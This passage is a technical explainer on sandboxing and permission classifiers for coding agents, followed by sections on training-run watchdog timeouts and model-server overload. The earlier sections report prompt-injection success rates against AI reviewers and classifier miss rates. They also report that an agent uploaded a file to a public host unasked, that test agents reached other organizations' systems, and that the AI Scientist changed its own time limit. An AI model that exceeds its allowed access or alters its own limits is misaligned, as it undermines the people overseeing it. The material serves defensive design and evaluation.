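Neither sandbox covers MCP tools, which connect an agent to other services through the Model Context Protocol. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. A sandbox rule that stops `cat` from reading a key file therefore doesn't stop Claude Code's built-in Read tool, which follows separate permission rules. Hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, have the user's full access. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container or Anthropic's separate sandbox program, so that one boundary also covers MCP tools, built-in tools and hooks.

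Codex always requires approval for an app or MCP call if the tool is labeled as destructive. This protection depends on the tool's developer labeling it correctly.

### Installing a package

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to add a date library to a JavaScript project, and the model generates the command `npm install date-fns`. The sandbox is on, and Claude Code is set to approve sandboxed commands automatically. The user answers any other permission prompts.

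1. Claude Code compares the command's text with the user's permission rules. If no rule blocks the command or requires a prompt, Claude Code approves it because it will run inside the sandbox.
2. Bubblewrap starts npm in its new namespaces, with settings that direct its network traffic to the proxy.
3. npm requests a connection to registry.npmjs.org. The allowlist is still empty, so the user gets a prompt and can allow the host for this session or permanently.
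4. The proxy looks up the host's address. If the name leads only to local addresses, such as the developer's own machine, the proxy refuses the connection.
5. npm downloads the package and writes it to the project directory. It normally keeps a cache in the user's home directory as well, and writing there fails unless the user has allowed it.
6. If the package includes an installation script, the script runs under the same restrictions as npm. It can read most of the computer's files but can connect only to allowed hosts.

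If the installation fails, the model can ask to retry outside the sandbox. The user then gets another prompt, labeled as unsandboxed. A user who has saved a rule allowing npm commands doesn't get this prompt, because the rule also approves the retry outside the sandbox. Users can prevent this by turning off unsandboxed retries in the settings.

In auto mode, a classifier handles the permission prompts. The model lists the hosts it needs along with the command, and the classifier evaluates them together. Approval allows access to those hosts for that command only.

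With Codex's default settings, npm has no network access, so Codex asks for approval before running the command. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex avoids the need for approval by installing the project's dependencies in a setup phase with network access. The agent then works offline by default. Codex removes passwords and other secrets before the agent starts, but they are present during setup, so a malicious installation script would have both the secrets and a network connection.

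None of these checks examines the package's code. If the package contains malicious code that stays inactive during installation, npm still writes it to the project directory. A developer who later runs the project in an ordinary terminal gives that code full access to the machine.

### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

A command inside bubblewrap or Seatbelt still makes its system calls to the host's kernel. Containers also share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug can affect every container on the host (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). A stricter seccomp filter exposes less of the kernel but breaks programs that need the blocked calls. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 different system calls.

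gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that handles the container's system calls itself and needs much less of the host kernel's functionality to do so.

A virtual machine goes further by giving each workload its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel. Processor features isolate the guest from the host, and a program called a virtual machine monitor supplies virtual disks and network cards. AWS built Firecracker, a small monitor, to run many short tasks from different customers on one server. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, while QEMU, a common alternative, has over 1.4 million. The smaller codebase leaves fewer places for a bug that could let a guest escape. Firecracker itself also runs in a sandbox that limits it to 24 system calls.

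Agache and colleagues report that a Firecracker virtual machine starts running application code in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory. AWS says the start-up figure is for the default machine size on a particular type of large server. Independently measured start-up times are longer, partly because they include more steps. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) timed platforms from the creation of the process to its end. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) timed the first reply from a newly started function that did no work. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing product, Edera, timed the start of a complete container.

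| Measurement | Ordinary container | gVisor | Small virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agache and colleagues, start to application code | – | – | Under 125 ms (Firecracker) |
| *A Fresh Look*, whole life of the process | – | – | About 350 ms (Firecracker) |
| *Are Unikernels Ready*, first reply from a Go function | Slightly faster than the virtual machine | About 656 ms | Over 330 ms |
| *Goldilocks Isolation*, complete container start | 570 ms | 680 ms | 2,400 ms (Firecracker) |

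gVisor and virtual machines rank in opposite order in the two most recent comparisons, so the surrounding software matters as much as the isolation method. Docker's background service alone added about 250 milliseconds in the 2021 tests.

How much these delays matter for a coding agent depends on how often it needs a new environment. A 2.4-second start-up adds about 0.5% to the 8.1-minute median task that Zheng and colleagues measured. But if every command had its own virtual machine, starting the machine would take 48 times as long as running a 50-millisecond Python command. *Sandlock* (2026) uses that example to argue for lighter sandboxes that start in under 10 milliseconds without administrator rights. Operators can also hide the delay by starting machines in advance, as AWS does for Lambda, its service for running short functions.

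gVisor also slows some operations while a program runs. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), a study of healthcare agents, it added 2–5 milliseconds to each new network connection and about 20–40% to the time for reading files sequentially. Neither mattered much there, because each reply from the model took 500–3,000 milliseconds. Coding agents do more work with files, particularly when they install packages and run tests, so they could lose more time. *Sandlock* adds that some build tools depend on details of system calls that gVisor doesn't reproduce exactly.

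Compatibility is also a problem for virtual machines on developers' computers, and developers have a reason to turn off a sandbox if their tools fail inside it. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five sandboxes for coding agents on macOS using 23 tests of everyday capabilities. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, the paper's own system, each passed 19 tests, and the other three each passed 12.

### Asking the user, using a classifier or enforcing a rule

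In an example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. A permission prompt would show the user the command before it ran. A classifier could compare the command with the request and block it because the user might have meant only the branches on their own machine. A sandbox would check only whether the server was on the allowlist, and it usually would be, because the agent needs the server to upload code.

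A malicious installation script is like the tampered test file in the pytest example. The user and the classifier receive only the harmless-looking command `npm install`, but the sandbox can block the script's attempt to upload data.

Users approve almost every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so these rates alone don't show that users miss dangerous ones. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

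The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had none of their own code to lose. Developers working on their own projects might be more careful.

The same testing article reports that auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. Auto mode lets the agent use read-only tools and edit files inside the project without review. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier, which is a language model. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or tool output. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier, and instructions hidden in a file don't reach the classifier directly.

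The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second considers the same information again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic measured how each arrangement performed on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Sample | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
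| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send out private data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, so it is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A request to clean up a pull request, for example, doesn't clearly authorize overwriting its history.

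Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a safety company, to attack the classifier with synthetic examples. After Anthropic made changes, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

All of these figures come from Anthropic or from work it paid for. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside stress test with much worse results. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). The test deliberately varied its requests, and the 81.0% includes actions that never reach the classifier, such as file edits inside the project. Among actions that did reach it, the miss rate was still 70.3%.

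Codex has a similar reviewer, called Auto-review, but uses it only for actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox. Anthropic commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times against each model. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

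This comparison is weak evidence of which reviewer is better. Without any review, only 0.09% of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded, so auto mode had very few to block. Auto-review reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports 84% fewer permission prompts with sandboxing in internal use but gives no sample size. The figure measures convenience and doesn't show how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. It does suggest why a sandbox helps with approval fatigue, since users who see fewer prompts can give each one more attention.

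A sandbox can also give a reviewer better evidence. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that users had requested and Claude Code's auto mode allowed, with GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Anthropic's usual classifier model. One ran a compiled deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database update that also deleted three tables. Neither effect was clear from the command's text. The paper's system runs each command in a sandbox first and gives the reviewer a report of what changed. With that report, the reviewer blocked both commands. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the sandbox added roughly 0.5 seconds to each allowed command.

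### Permitted access and configuration

In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agents in separate gVisor sandboxes and had one take a screenshot of a website. The agent's chat interface couldn't display the picture, so the agent, without being asked, uploaded it to a public image-hosting service and replied with a link. The picture showed a public page and the upload did no harm, but the sandbox's network access would also have let the agent upload a confidential document.

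A domain allowlist reduces this risk, although Anthropic warns that a broad entry such as github.com can still let private data out. The proxy normally doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't tell an upload of confidential code from a routine one. Auto mode's classifier now receives the destination's status (public, private or trusted) for code uploads, which gives it some basis for telling them apart.

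Configuration can also remove protection without the user noticing. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code fails open by default, meaning it runs commands without a sandbox. Administrators can make it refuse to start instead. Codex's Auto-review fails closed, so an action doesn't run if the reviewer breaks down or takes too long.

Exceptions also weaken the boundary. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so developers who use Docker often exempt its commands, which then run with the developer's full access. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents being tested had reached other organizations' systems. In Anthropic's case, the tests were misconfigured.

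### Keeping a limit out of the program's reach

A limit is unreliable if the program it restricts can change it. In 2024, the AI Scientist, an automated research system from Sakana AI, changed its own time limit.

The same problem arises with a sandbox's settings, which often sit in the project directory where the agent works. Claude Code therefore blocks sandboxed commands from writing to its settings files, its hooks and the shell's startup files, even in otherwise writable directories. A command that could edit these files might gain more access the next time it ran. Codex makes its own configuration directory and the project's `.git` directory read-only for commands in its default mode.

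File and network restrictions depend on each other. Without file restrictions, a command could change the settings that limit its network access, and without network restrictions, it could send out any private file it could read.

Firecracker enforces limits on disk and network traffic outside the virtual machine because, as Agache and colleagues explain, "we do not trust the guest to implement its own limits". Even a program with full control of the guest kernel can't raise these limits.

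Credentials can also stay outside the sandbox, so that an agent can't get them by reading the files inside it. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the sandbox holds only a restricted credential for git, the version-control program. A proxy outside the sandbox checks the git request, including which branch the agent wants to change, then adds the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub.

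For a time limit, this means keeping both the clock and the configured value in a process that the agent's commands can't modify or kill. If the agent framework enforces the limit from outside the sandbox, a command can't give itself more time.

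## Watchdog timeouts in large training runs

A time limit can also stop a program that has stalled without an error. Stalls are a particular problem in training large models, where thousands of GPUs work on one job and a fault in one can leave all the others waiting. A watchdog timeout ends the stalled job after a set time so that operators can repair and restart it.

### Why one GPU stops the others

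Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In each step, the GPUs calculate gradients from different pieces of data. Gradients show how each parameter should change, and the GPUs combine them so that every copy of the model gets the same update.

GPUs in a large training run combine their results through collective operations, in which every GPU in a group exchanges data. The most familiar one, all-reduce, adds up a number from each GPU and gives all of them the total. If four GPUs hold the values 2, 4, 1 and 5 for one parameter, each has 12 afterward. If the fourth GPU stalls before sending its 5, the other three can't calculate the total or finish the step. Large models are also split across GPUs, so a stalled group soon blocks other groups that need its results.

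Most large runs on NVIDIA hardware use the company's NCCL library for these exchanges. *CCL-D* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that all GPUs in a group must perform the same operations with the same settings. In 58.9% of the hangs it reports from a year in production, some GPUs started an operation that didn't match the others'. Hardware or driver faults caused 29.3%, and in the remaining 11.8% some GPUs never entered the operation.

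A hang is easy to miss on a monitoring screen because a waiting GPU looks busy. It runs a small program that repeatedly checks whether data has arrived. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) lists 100% GPU utilization as a known symptom of an NCCL hang.

### From a stall to a restart

PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models, runs a watchdog in each training process. If a collective operation exceeds the timeout, the watchdog ends the process. The default timeout is 10 minutes for NCCL and 30 minutes for other communication libraries, according to PyTorch's *Distributed communication package*. NCCL's default used to be 30 minutes. PyTorch's *Change ProcessGroupNCCL default timeout to 10 min* explains that the developers shortened it to save cluster time during hangs. They expected collective operations to time out within seconds and allowed the extra minutes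 for unusual cases.

The process can't skip the failed operation, because a training program queues work for the GPU without waiting for the results. Later calculations may already be in the queue and could run on corrupted data. The watchdog can also get stuck, because it calls some of the same libraries. PyTorch therefore has a second monitor that ends the process if it detects no activity from the watchdog.

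On 16,384 GPUs, a 10-minute timeout costs

16,384 × 10/60 ≈ 2,731 GPU-hours

for every stall, before anyone has started to look for the cause. With the old 30-minute default, the cost would be 8,192 GPU-hours.

The error message does little to help diagnose a timeout. In the forum thread *How to set NCCL timeout to infinity*, a watchdog reported that an all-reduce had exceeded its 30-minute limit by 4.5 seconds. The reply explained how to set a very high limit but warned that some process had probably stalled, crashed or fallen out of step. *SCOUT* (2026) points out that the first process to report the timeout may be a healthy one waiting for the faulty one. Its diagnostic system runs separate observer processes with their own communication channel, so they can still compare the GPUs' progress when the training job is stuck.

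Finding the fault can take much longer than the timeout. On a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, Gu and colleagues recorded 91 interruptions in three months. Hangs and slowdowns made up 35.2% of them but took 70 hours to diagnose, or 58.8% of the total diagnosis time.

Operators then replace the faulty machine and restart the job. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports keeping four spare servers in addition to the 60 in use, which held the 480 GPUs that trained the model. The restarted job loads the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and other information it needs to continue, such as its position in the training data. It has to repeat all the work done since that checkpoint.

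### Interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes such failures in detail. During 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, Meta's job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions for maintenance or configuration changes. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Including the planned interruptions, the average is one every 2.78 hours, which matches the figure some later papers give for hardware failures.

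Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the interruptions, more than any other component. Automation handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three needed significant manual work. The run spent over 90% of its time on useful training.

Meta listed only seven interruptions as watchdog timeouts of unknown cause. At 10 minutes each, they would have wasted about 19,000 GPU-hours, less than 0.1% of the total. Timeouts may have wasted more than that, because a broken network card or switch can also go unnoticed until a collective operation times out, and Meta would have listed that failure under the component. If all 419 failures had each taken 10 minutes to detect, the run would have lost 70 hours, or 5.4% of the 54 days.

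### How often to save a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in a failure, but saving them can hold up training. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation of the usual rule, which J. W. Young published in 1974. The time lost per failure is

lost time = (M / I) × C + I / 2 + R

where M is the mean time between failures, I is the interval between checkpoints, C is the time training stops for each one, and R is the time needed to recover. The job saves M / I checkpoints between failures. A failure happens, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so it destroys I / 2 of work. Setting the derivative with respect to I to zero gives

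I = √(2 × C × M)

If a checkpoint takes one minute and a failure occurs every 3.1 hours (186 minutes), the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes.

| Interval | Time spent saving, per failure | Work repeated, per failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 37.2 min | 2.5 min | 39.7 min |
| 10 min | 18.6 min | 5 min | 23.6 min |
| 19 min | 9.8 min | 9.5 min | 19.3 min |
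| 30 min | 6.2 min | 15 min | 21.2 min |
| 60 min | 3.1 min | 30 min | 33.1 min |

The total is lowest where the two overheads are equal, and it changes little near that point, so operators don't need to know the failure rate precisely. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) shows that the formula isn't exact for any common failure pattern but works as a first approximation for many.

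Even at the best interval, checkpoints and repeated work would take about 10% of the time. Meta lost less than 10% to all causes, so its checkpoints probably stopped training for less than a minute. C includes only the time training is paused, so a system can reduce it by copying the data to ordinary memory and finishing the save in the background. With a pause of one second, the best interval falls to about 2.5 minutes and the loss to 1.3%.

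The watchdog timeout adds to the lost time but doesn't change the best checkpoint interval. A hung job stops saving checkpoints, so a 10-minute timeout adds 10 minutes whichever interval the operator chose.

### ByteDance's ByteRobust

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that tries to find faults before the timeout expires. ByteDance recorded 5,506 hangs across 778,135 training jobs in three months, or 9.9% of all incidents.

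A program on each machine checks the hardware and operating system every few seconds without putting any load on the GPUs. A controller outside the training job collects the results and decides what to do.

| Fault | Time to detect with ByteRobust | Time to detect with the timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Network card crash | 30 s | About 10 min |
| Network switch down | 60 s | About 10 min |
| GPU lost | 10 s | About 10 min |
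| Operating-system kernel fault | 2 s | About 10 min |

On 9,600 GPUs, detecting a lost GPU in 10 seconds instead of 10 minutes saves about 1,570 GPU-hours.

Some hangs trigger none of these checks. If network traffic between the GPUs stays at zero for 10 minutes, ByteRobust collects a stack trace from every training process, which shows the function that process is running. In one example with 16 machines, most processes had reached the same point, but those on machines 12 to 15 were stuck in three different operations. All four machines belonged to one pipeline, a group that passes intermediate results from one machine to the next. ByteRobust removed the whole group without identifying the faulty machine.

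When ByteRobust removes a whole pipeline, it deliberately removes healthy machines along with the faulty ones. In a 9,600-GPU job, a pipeline has eight machines, and usually only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept the waste because the rest of the job can resume sooner. In another case, ByteRobust removed six machines after a hang, and it took several days of testing to show that two had defective GPUs.

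ByteRobust keeps enough spare machines ready to cover 99% of cases, based on past failure rates, which meant four spares for a job on 1,024 machines. It saves a checkpoint after every step and keeps a second copy on a machine outside the group, since it might remove the whole group at once. In a benchmark on 16,384 GPUs, each checkpoint paused training for 0.02 seconds. With that pause and Llama 3's failure rate, Young's formula gives a checkpoint interval of about 21 seconds, so saving at every step is reasonable.

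ByteDance used ByteRobust for two production runs on 9,600 GPUs, one lasting three months and the other one month. Productive time was up to 97% of the total in the three-month run and somewhat lower in the one-month run, whose code needed more custom changes. Neither run had a comparison without ByteRobust, so the 97% doesn't show how much the system contributed, and the detection times are better evidence of its effect.

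Replacing machines doesn't fix a software bug, because the new ones run the same code. ByteRobust therefore reverts to an earlier version of the code if a job keeps failing after a restart. Only 5 of 26 hangs in ByteDance's largest jobs came from users' code, whereas mismatched operations accounted for a large share of cases in Gu and colleagues' data. However, the two papers classify causes differently, and 26 is a small sample.

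### Runs with 100,000 GPUs

Meta has since trained on much larger clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a job on about 32,000 GPUs still spent 95–97% of its time training. Watchdog timeouts caused 61 (9.0%) of the job's unexpected interruptions, compared with 1.7% in the Llama 3 run.

One estimate for a job on 100,000 GPUs is a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave as little as 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. If the job also had to wait for a 10-minute watchdog timeout before restarting, it would lose those 8 minutes too.

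One solution avoids restarting the whole job. It divides the GPUs into 12 replicas, each with 8,192 GPUs and a complete copy of the model. A training step takes about 20 seconds, and if a replica fails to exchange its gradients within 60 seconds, the other 11 continue without it. Once repaired, the replica copies the current parameters from a healthy one and rejoins.

Meta calculates that this raises productive time from 44% to 80%, assuming each failure stops training for three minutes in total. In its single test on 98,000 GPUs, training stopped for about three minutes when a replica failed and another 100 seconds when it came back. With those times, productive time comes to about 72%. Meta identified two causes of the extra delay but had not yet repeated the test.

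The failure rate is also uncertain. If each server had eight GPUs and failed as often as servers did in the 32,000-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU job would have a failure about every 50 minutes. An ordinary full restart would then still allow roughly 80% productive time, and the new method would gain much less.

Even larger clusters have been studied only in simulation. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates up to 600,000 GPUs and gives several groups of them the same data, so that training can continue if one group fails. This takes two to three times as much computation.

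### Choosing the timeout

A short timeout can end a job that is slow but healthy, while a long one leaves GPUs idle for longer after a real hang. The wasted GPU time grows with the size of the job. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* reports raising the timeout from 10 to 30 minutes on 16 GPUs, where a 30-minute stall wastes 8 GPU-hours. The same stall on 16,384 GPUs wastes 8,192 GPU-hours.

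Suppose that 97% of the operations still running after five minutes will never finish, and that a restart takes 20 minutes, including repeated work. For every 100 operations that reach five minutes, waiting until ten minutes would save at most three restarts, or 60 minutes, but would add five minutes to each of the other 97, or 485 minutes in total. Waiting would be worthwhile only if restarts took more than about 160 minutes or if far more operations recovered.

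Ordinary slowness rarely comes close to a limit of several minutes. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that competing programs and network problems slow training by 34.59% on average, which would lengthen a 20-second step to about 27 seconds. Steps that are slow for a known reason pose a greater risk. In Meta's large jobs, the first step after a restart can take several minutes because the software must compile code and load data. A 60-second limit on every operation could end the job during that step, and the job would then restart and fail at the same point. Operators can avoid this by allowing more time during start-up or by finishing the slow preparation before the GPUs start waiting for one another.

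### Failures that a timeout cannot detect

Watchdog timeouts protect a run's progress but do not constrain what the model learns. If a model learns to write malware from its training data, the GPUs still exchange gradients on time, so the watchdog does not fire.

Timeouts also miss faulty arithmetic. Some damaged processors return wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The collective operation finishes normally and spreads the error to every GPU. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, this and other numerical problems caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers after investigations that took hours to days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million.

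To detect these faults, ByteRobust monitors the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, and reacts if it rises fivefold or is no longer a valid number. Engineers can then run the same small model on every machine and compare the results bit by bit. These checks can reveal broken calculations, but they would miss a model that is learning harmful material efficiently, because its loss falls as normal.

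The recovery method can affect training slightly, because a job that continues without one replica learns from less data in each step. Salpekar and colleagues tested this by repeatedly removing replicas while training smaller models on 256 GPUs. The loss fluctuated more for a while, but the final models performed about as well as those trained without failures.

Corruption also makes the newest checkpoint unreliable, because the job may have saved it after the error occurred. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend keeping more than one checkpoint, so operators can return to one from before the fault.

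## Timeouts and retries against an overloaded model server

A watchdog timeout ends one training job, which then restarts. A server that runs a trained model, by contrast, has many clients, each with its own timeout. When the server falls behind, clients give up and resend their requests, which adds to its workload when it is already too slow.

OpenAI's Python SDK times out after 600 seconds and retries twice by default, according to the code change *chore(internal): change default timeout to an int* (2025). In the forum thread *API Dashboard Shows More Requests Than Sent via Python SDK*, a developer found that OpenAI's servers had generated two responses to a single request. According to the reply, the SDK retries after a timeout, and the server may have generated a response the client never received.

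A large number of duplicate responses can keep a server overloaded after the original cause has gone. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, produced this kind of overload on a test server and compared ways to end it. Cancellation tells the server to stop working for a client that has left. In their tests, it never restored normal service by itself while clients kept retrying.

### How a model server processes a request

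Zhang and Wang used vLLM, a program that runs language models and answers requests over a network. It handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A request passes through three stages:

1. In the waiting queue, the request waits until vLLM's scheduler adds it to the batch of requests it is running.
2. In prefill, the GPU processes the prompt and produces the first token of the reply.
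3. In decode, the GPU produces the rest of the reply, one token per step.

A step is one pass of the GPU over the current batch. In most of the tests, a step could include up to 8,192 tokens, so a 12,000-token prompt needed more than one. vLLM issues steps in advance, so when a client disconnects, up to two steps of its request may already be on the GPU, which still completes them.

Zhang and Wang distinguish between calls, attempts and executions. A call is one request that the application wants answered. The client makes an attempt each time it sends that request, and an execution is the work vLLM does for an attempt. A call with three retries has four attempts and can create four executions.

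Suppose an agent sends a 12,000-token prompt, gives up after 120 seconds and sends it again. The cost of the retry depends on what happens to the first execution:

- Without cancellation, the first execution keeps running with nobody waiting for it, and the retry starts a second one.
- With cancellation, vLLM ends the first execution and starts the second from the beginning, except for any part of the prompt still in its cache.
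- With request coalescing, a proxy in front of vLLM connects the retry to the first execution, so vLLM does the work only once.

### A 107-second overload

Zhang and Wang tested three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one NVIDIA H100 GPU: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first measured how many calls per second each model could handle by raising the load in five-minute stages until the waiting queue began to grow. For Qwen2.5-7B, calls then arrived at 3.388 per second and the queue grew by 0.605 per second, so the server's capacity was the difference, 2.78 calls per second.

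Each run had three phases:

| Phase | Length | New calls, relative to capacity | New calls per second (Qwen2.5-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 120 s | 0.6 | 1.67 |
| Pulse | 107 s | 2.7 | 7.51 |
| Recovery period | 720 s | 0.6 | 1.67 |

Prompts averaged 12,000 tokens and replies about 400, close to the averages in a record of real conversations. The client timed out each attempt 120 seconds after sending it. With retries on, it retried up to three times, waiting a random 0.25–3 seconds before each retry. New calls arrived on schedule even when earlier ones were still unanswered.

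Zhang and Wang counted a call as delivered if the client received the complete reply within 840 seconds, which allows for four attempts and the longest possible waits between them. They counted the service as recovered once it answered at least 98% of new calls within 120 seconds for two minutes in a row, with almost nothing left in the queue.

Simple arithmetic predicts what happens without retries. During the pulse, calls arrive at 1.7 times capacity more than the server can handle, which leaves

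1.7 × 107 ≈ 182 seconds

of work at full speed. After the pulse, new calls take up 60% of capacity and the remaining 40% goes to the backlog, which therefore takes

182 / 0.4 = 455 seconds

to clear. Service should return about seven and a half minutes after the pulse.

With retries, the backlog may never clear. A call that arrives at the end of the pulse has 182 seconds of work ahead of it, but its client waits only 120. The client gives up and retries, and the new attempt joins the queue behind everyone else's. If every attempt times out, each call creates four executions, and the load is

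0.6 × 4 = 2.4 times capacity.

The server then has more than twice as much work as it can do, even though new calls arrive no faster than before the pulse.

### Results with and without retries

The results for Qwen2.5-7B matched this arithmetic closely. Qwen3-14B followed the same pattern:

| Retries | Cancellation | Calls from the recovery period delivered, Qwen2.5-7B | Time to recover, Qwen2.5-7B | Calls from the recovery period delivered, Qwen3-14B |
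|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 72.4–74.8% | 480–540 s | 72.9–75.4% |
| Off | On | 89.0–91.4% | 360 s | 92.0–95.5% |
| On | Off | 0% | Not within 720 s | 0% |
| On | On | 13.3–15.2% | Not within 720 s | 28.1–35.7% |

Without retries or cancellation, the server lost about a quarter of these calls. Most of that loss was unavoidable, because any call that arrives before the backlog shrinks from 182 seconds of work to 120 will time out. The backlog takes 155 seconds to shrink that far, which is 22% of the recovery period.

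With retries on and cancellation off, vLLM accepted executions at 2.33–2.47 times capacity and completed them at 95.1–97.6% of capacity. An operator who looked only at completed work would think the server was performing well. But none of those completions answered a call from the recovery period in time, because the clients had already stopped waiting.

With retries on, cancellation increased deliveries but did not restore service. Across all these tests, the server delivered 12–38% of the calls from the recovery period when cancellation was used. For Qwen2.5-7B, most of those deliveries came after the period had ended, when no new calls were arriving. Without retries, cancellation worked as intended, because vLLM stopped processing requests from clients that had left and recovered sooner.

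A smaller pulse did less harm. A pulse at 1.5 times capacity left a backlog of 54 seconds of work, and all three models recovered within 240 seconds even with retries on. A pulse at 2 times capacity left a backlog of 107 seconds, just under the 120-second timeout. With retries on, Qwen2.5-7B did not recover from that pulse, but the other two models did.

In the runs where those two models recovered, retries delivered every call from the recovery period, compared with 96.6% and 97.9% without retries, but recovery took 480–540 seconds instead of 360. Zhang and Wang ran each of these cases only once, so the exact point where retries become harmful is uncertain.

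### Why cancellation failed

In the runs that Zhang and Wang traced in detail, every recorded cancellation reached vLLM within half a second of the client leaving, so a delayed cancellation signal doesn't explain the failure.

Work already on the GPU explains part of it. With cancellation on, 79–85% of the prompt tokens that vLLM computed belonged to executions it later aborted. At the normal step size, about half of that work was in steps that vLLM had already issued and couldn't withdraw. Reducing the step size to 2,048 tokens cut this share to about a quarter and raised deliveries from 13.2–15.8% to 21.5–24.3%, but service still did not recover.

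The order of the queue seems to be the main reason. vLLM serves the oldest request first. With attempts arriving at 2.4 times capacity, the queue grows until the request at the front has waited almost 120 seconds, which is when its client gives up. The sequence for one call is then:

1. The call joins the back of a queue of about 800 attempts (2.4 × 2.78 × 120). The server can complete only about 330 in 120 seconds.
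2. Cancellations remove the attempts ahead of it as their clients give up, so it moves forward and reaches the front after almost 120 seconds.
3. vLLM starts prefill. The median retry that got this far had 0.22–0.47 seconds left before its timeout. Even on a lightly loaded server, the median complete reply took 4.5 seconds.
4. The client gives up and vLLM aborts the execution.
5. Within three seconds, the client sends a retry, which joins the back of the queue.

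About a quarter of retries never reached prefill. Aborting them saved the GPU work, but the client still sent another attempt. vLLM's cache did not help much because it held only the 2,000-token opening that all the prompts shared, so every new execution had to process about 10,000 tokens again.

Zhang and Wang say the timing is consistent with this loop but don't claim to have proved it. A later test of theirs supports the explanation. They capped the number of executions at the proxy with cancellation on, and service recovered when the proxy served the newest requests first but not when it served the oldest first.

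The loop also causes monitoring to undercount the server's work. vLLM's prompt-token counter includes a prompt only once the first token of the reply appears, so it leaves out executions that end during prefill. At the normal step size, the counter missed about half of the prompt tokens computed over the whole run and 86–94% in its last four minutes of new calls. An autoscaler that relied on this counter could treat the server as lightly loaded and fail to add capacity.

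### Metastable failures

A failure is metastable if it continues after its trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a general framework for such failures, which *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) summarizes and extends. A system is stable if its load is low enough for it to recover from any temporary overload. It is vulnerable if it can handle its normal load but a trigger could push it into lasting overload. A sustaining effect, such as retries, then keeps it overloaded.

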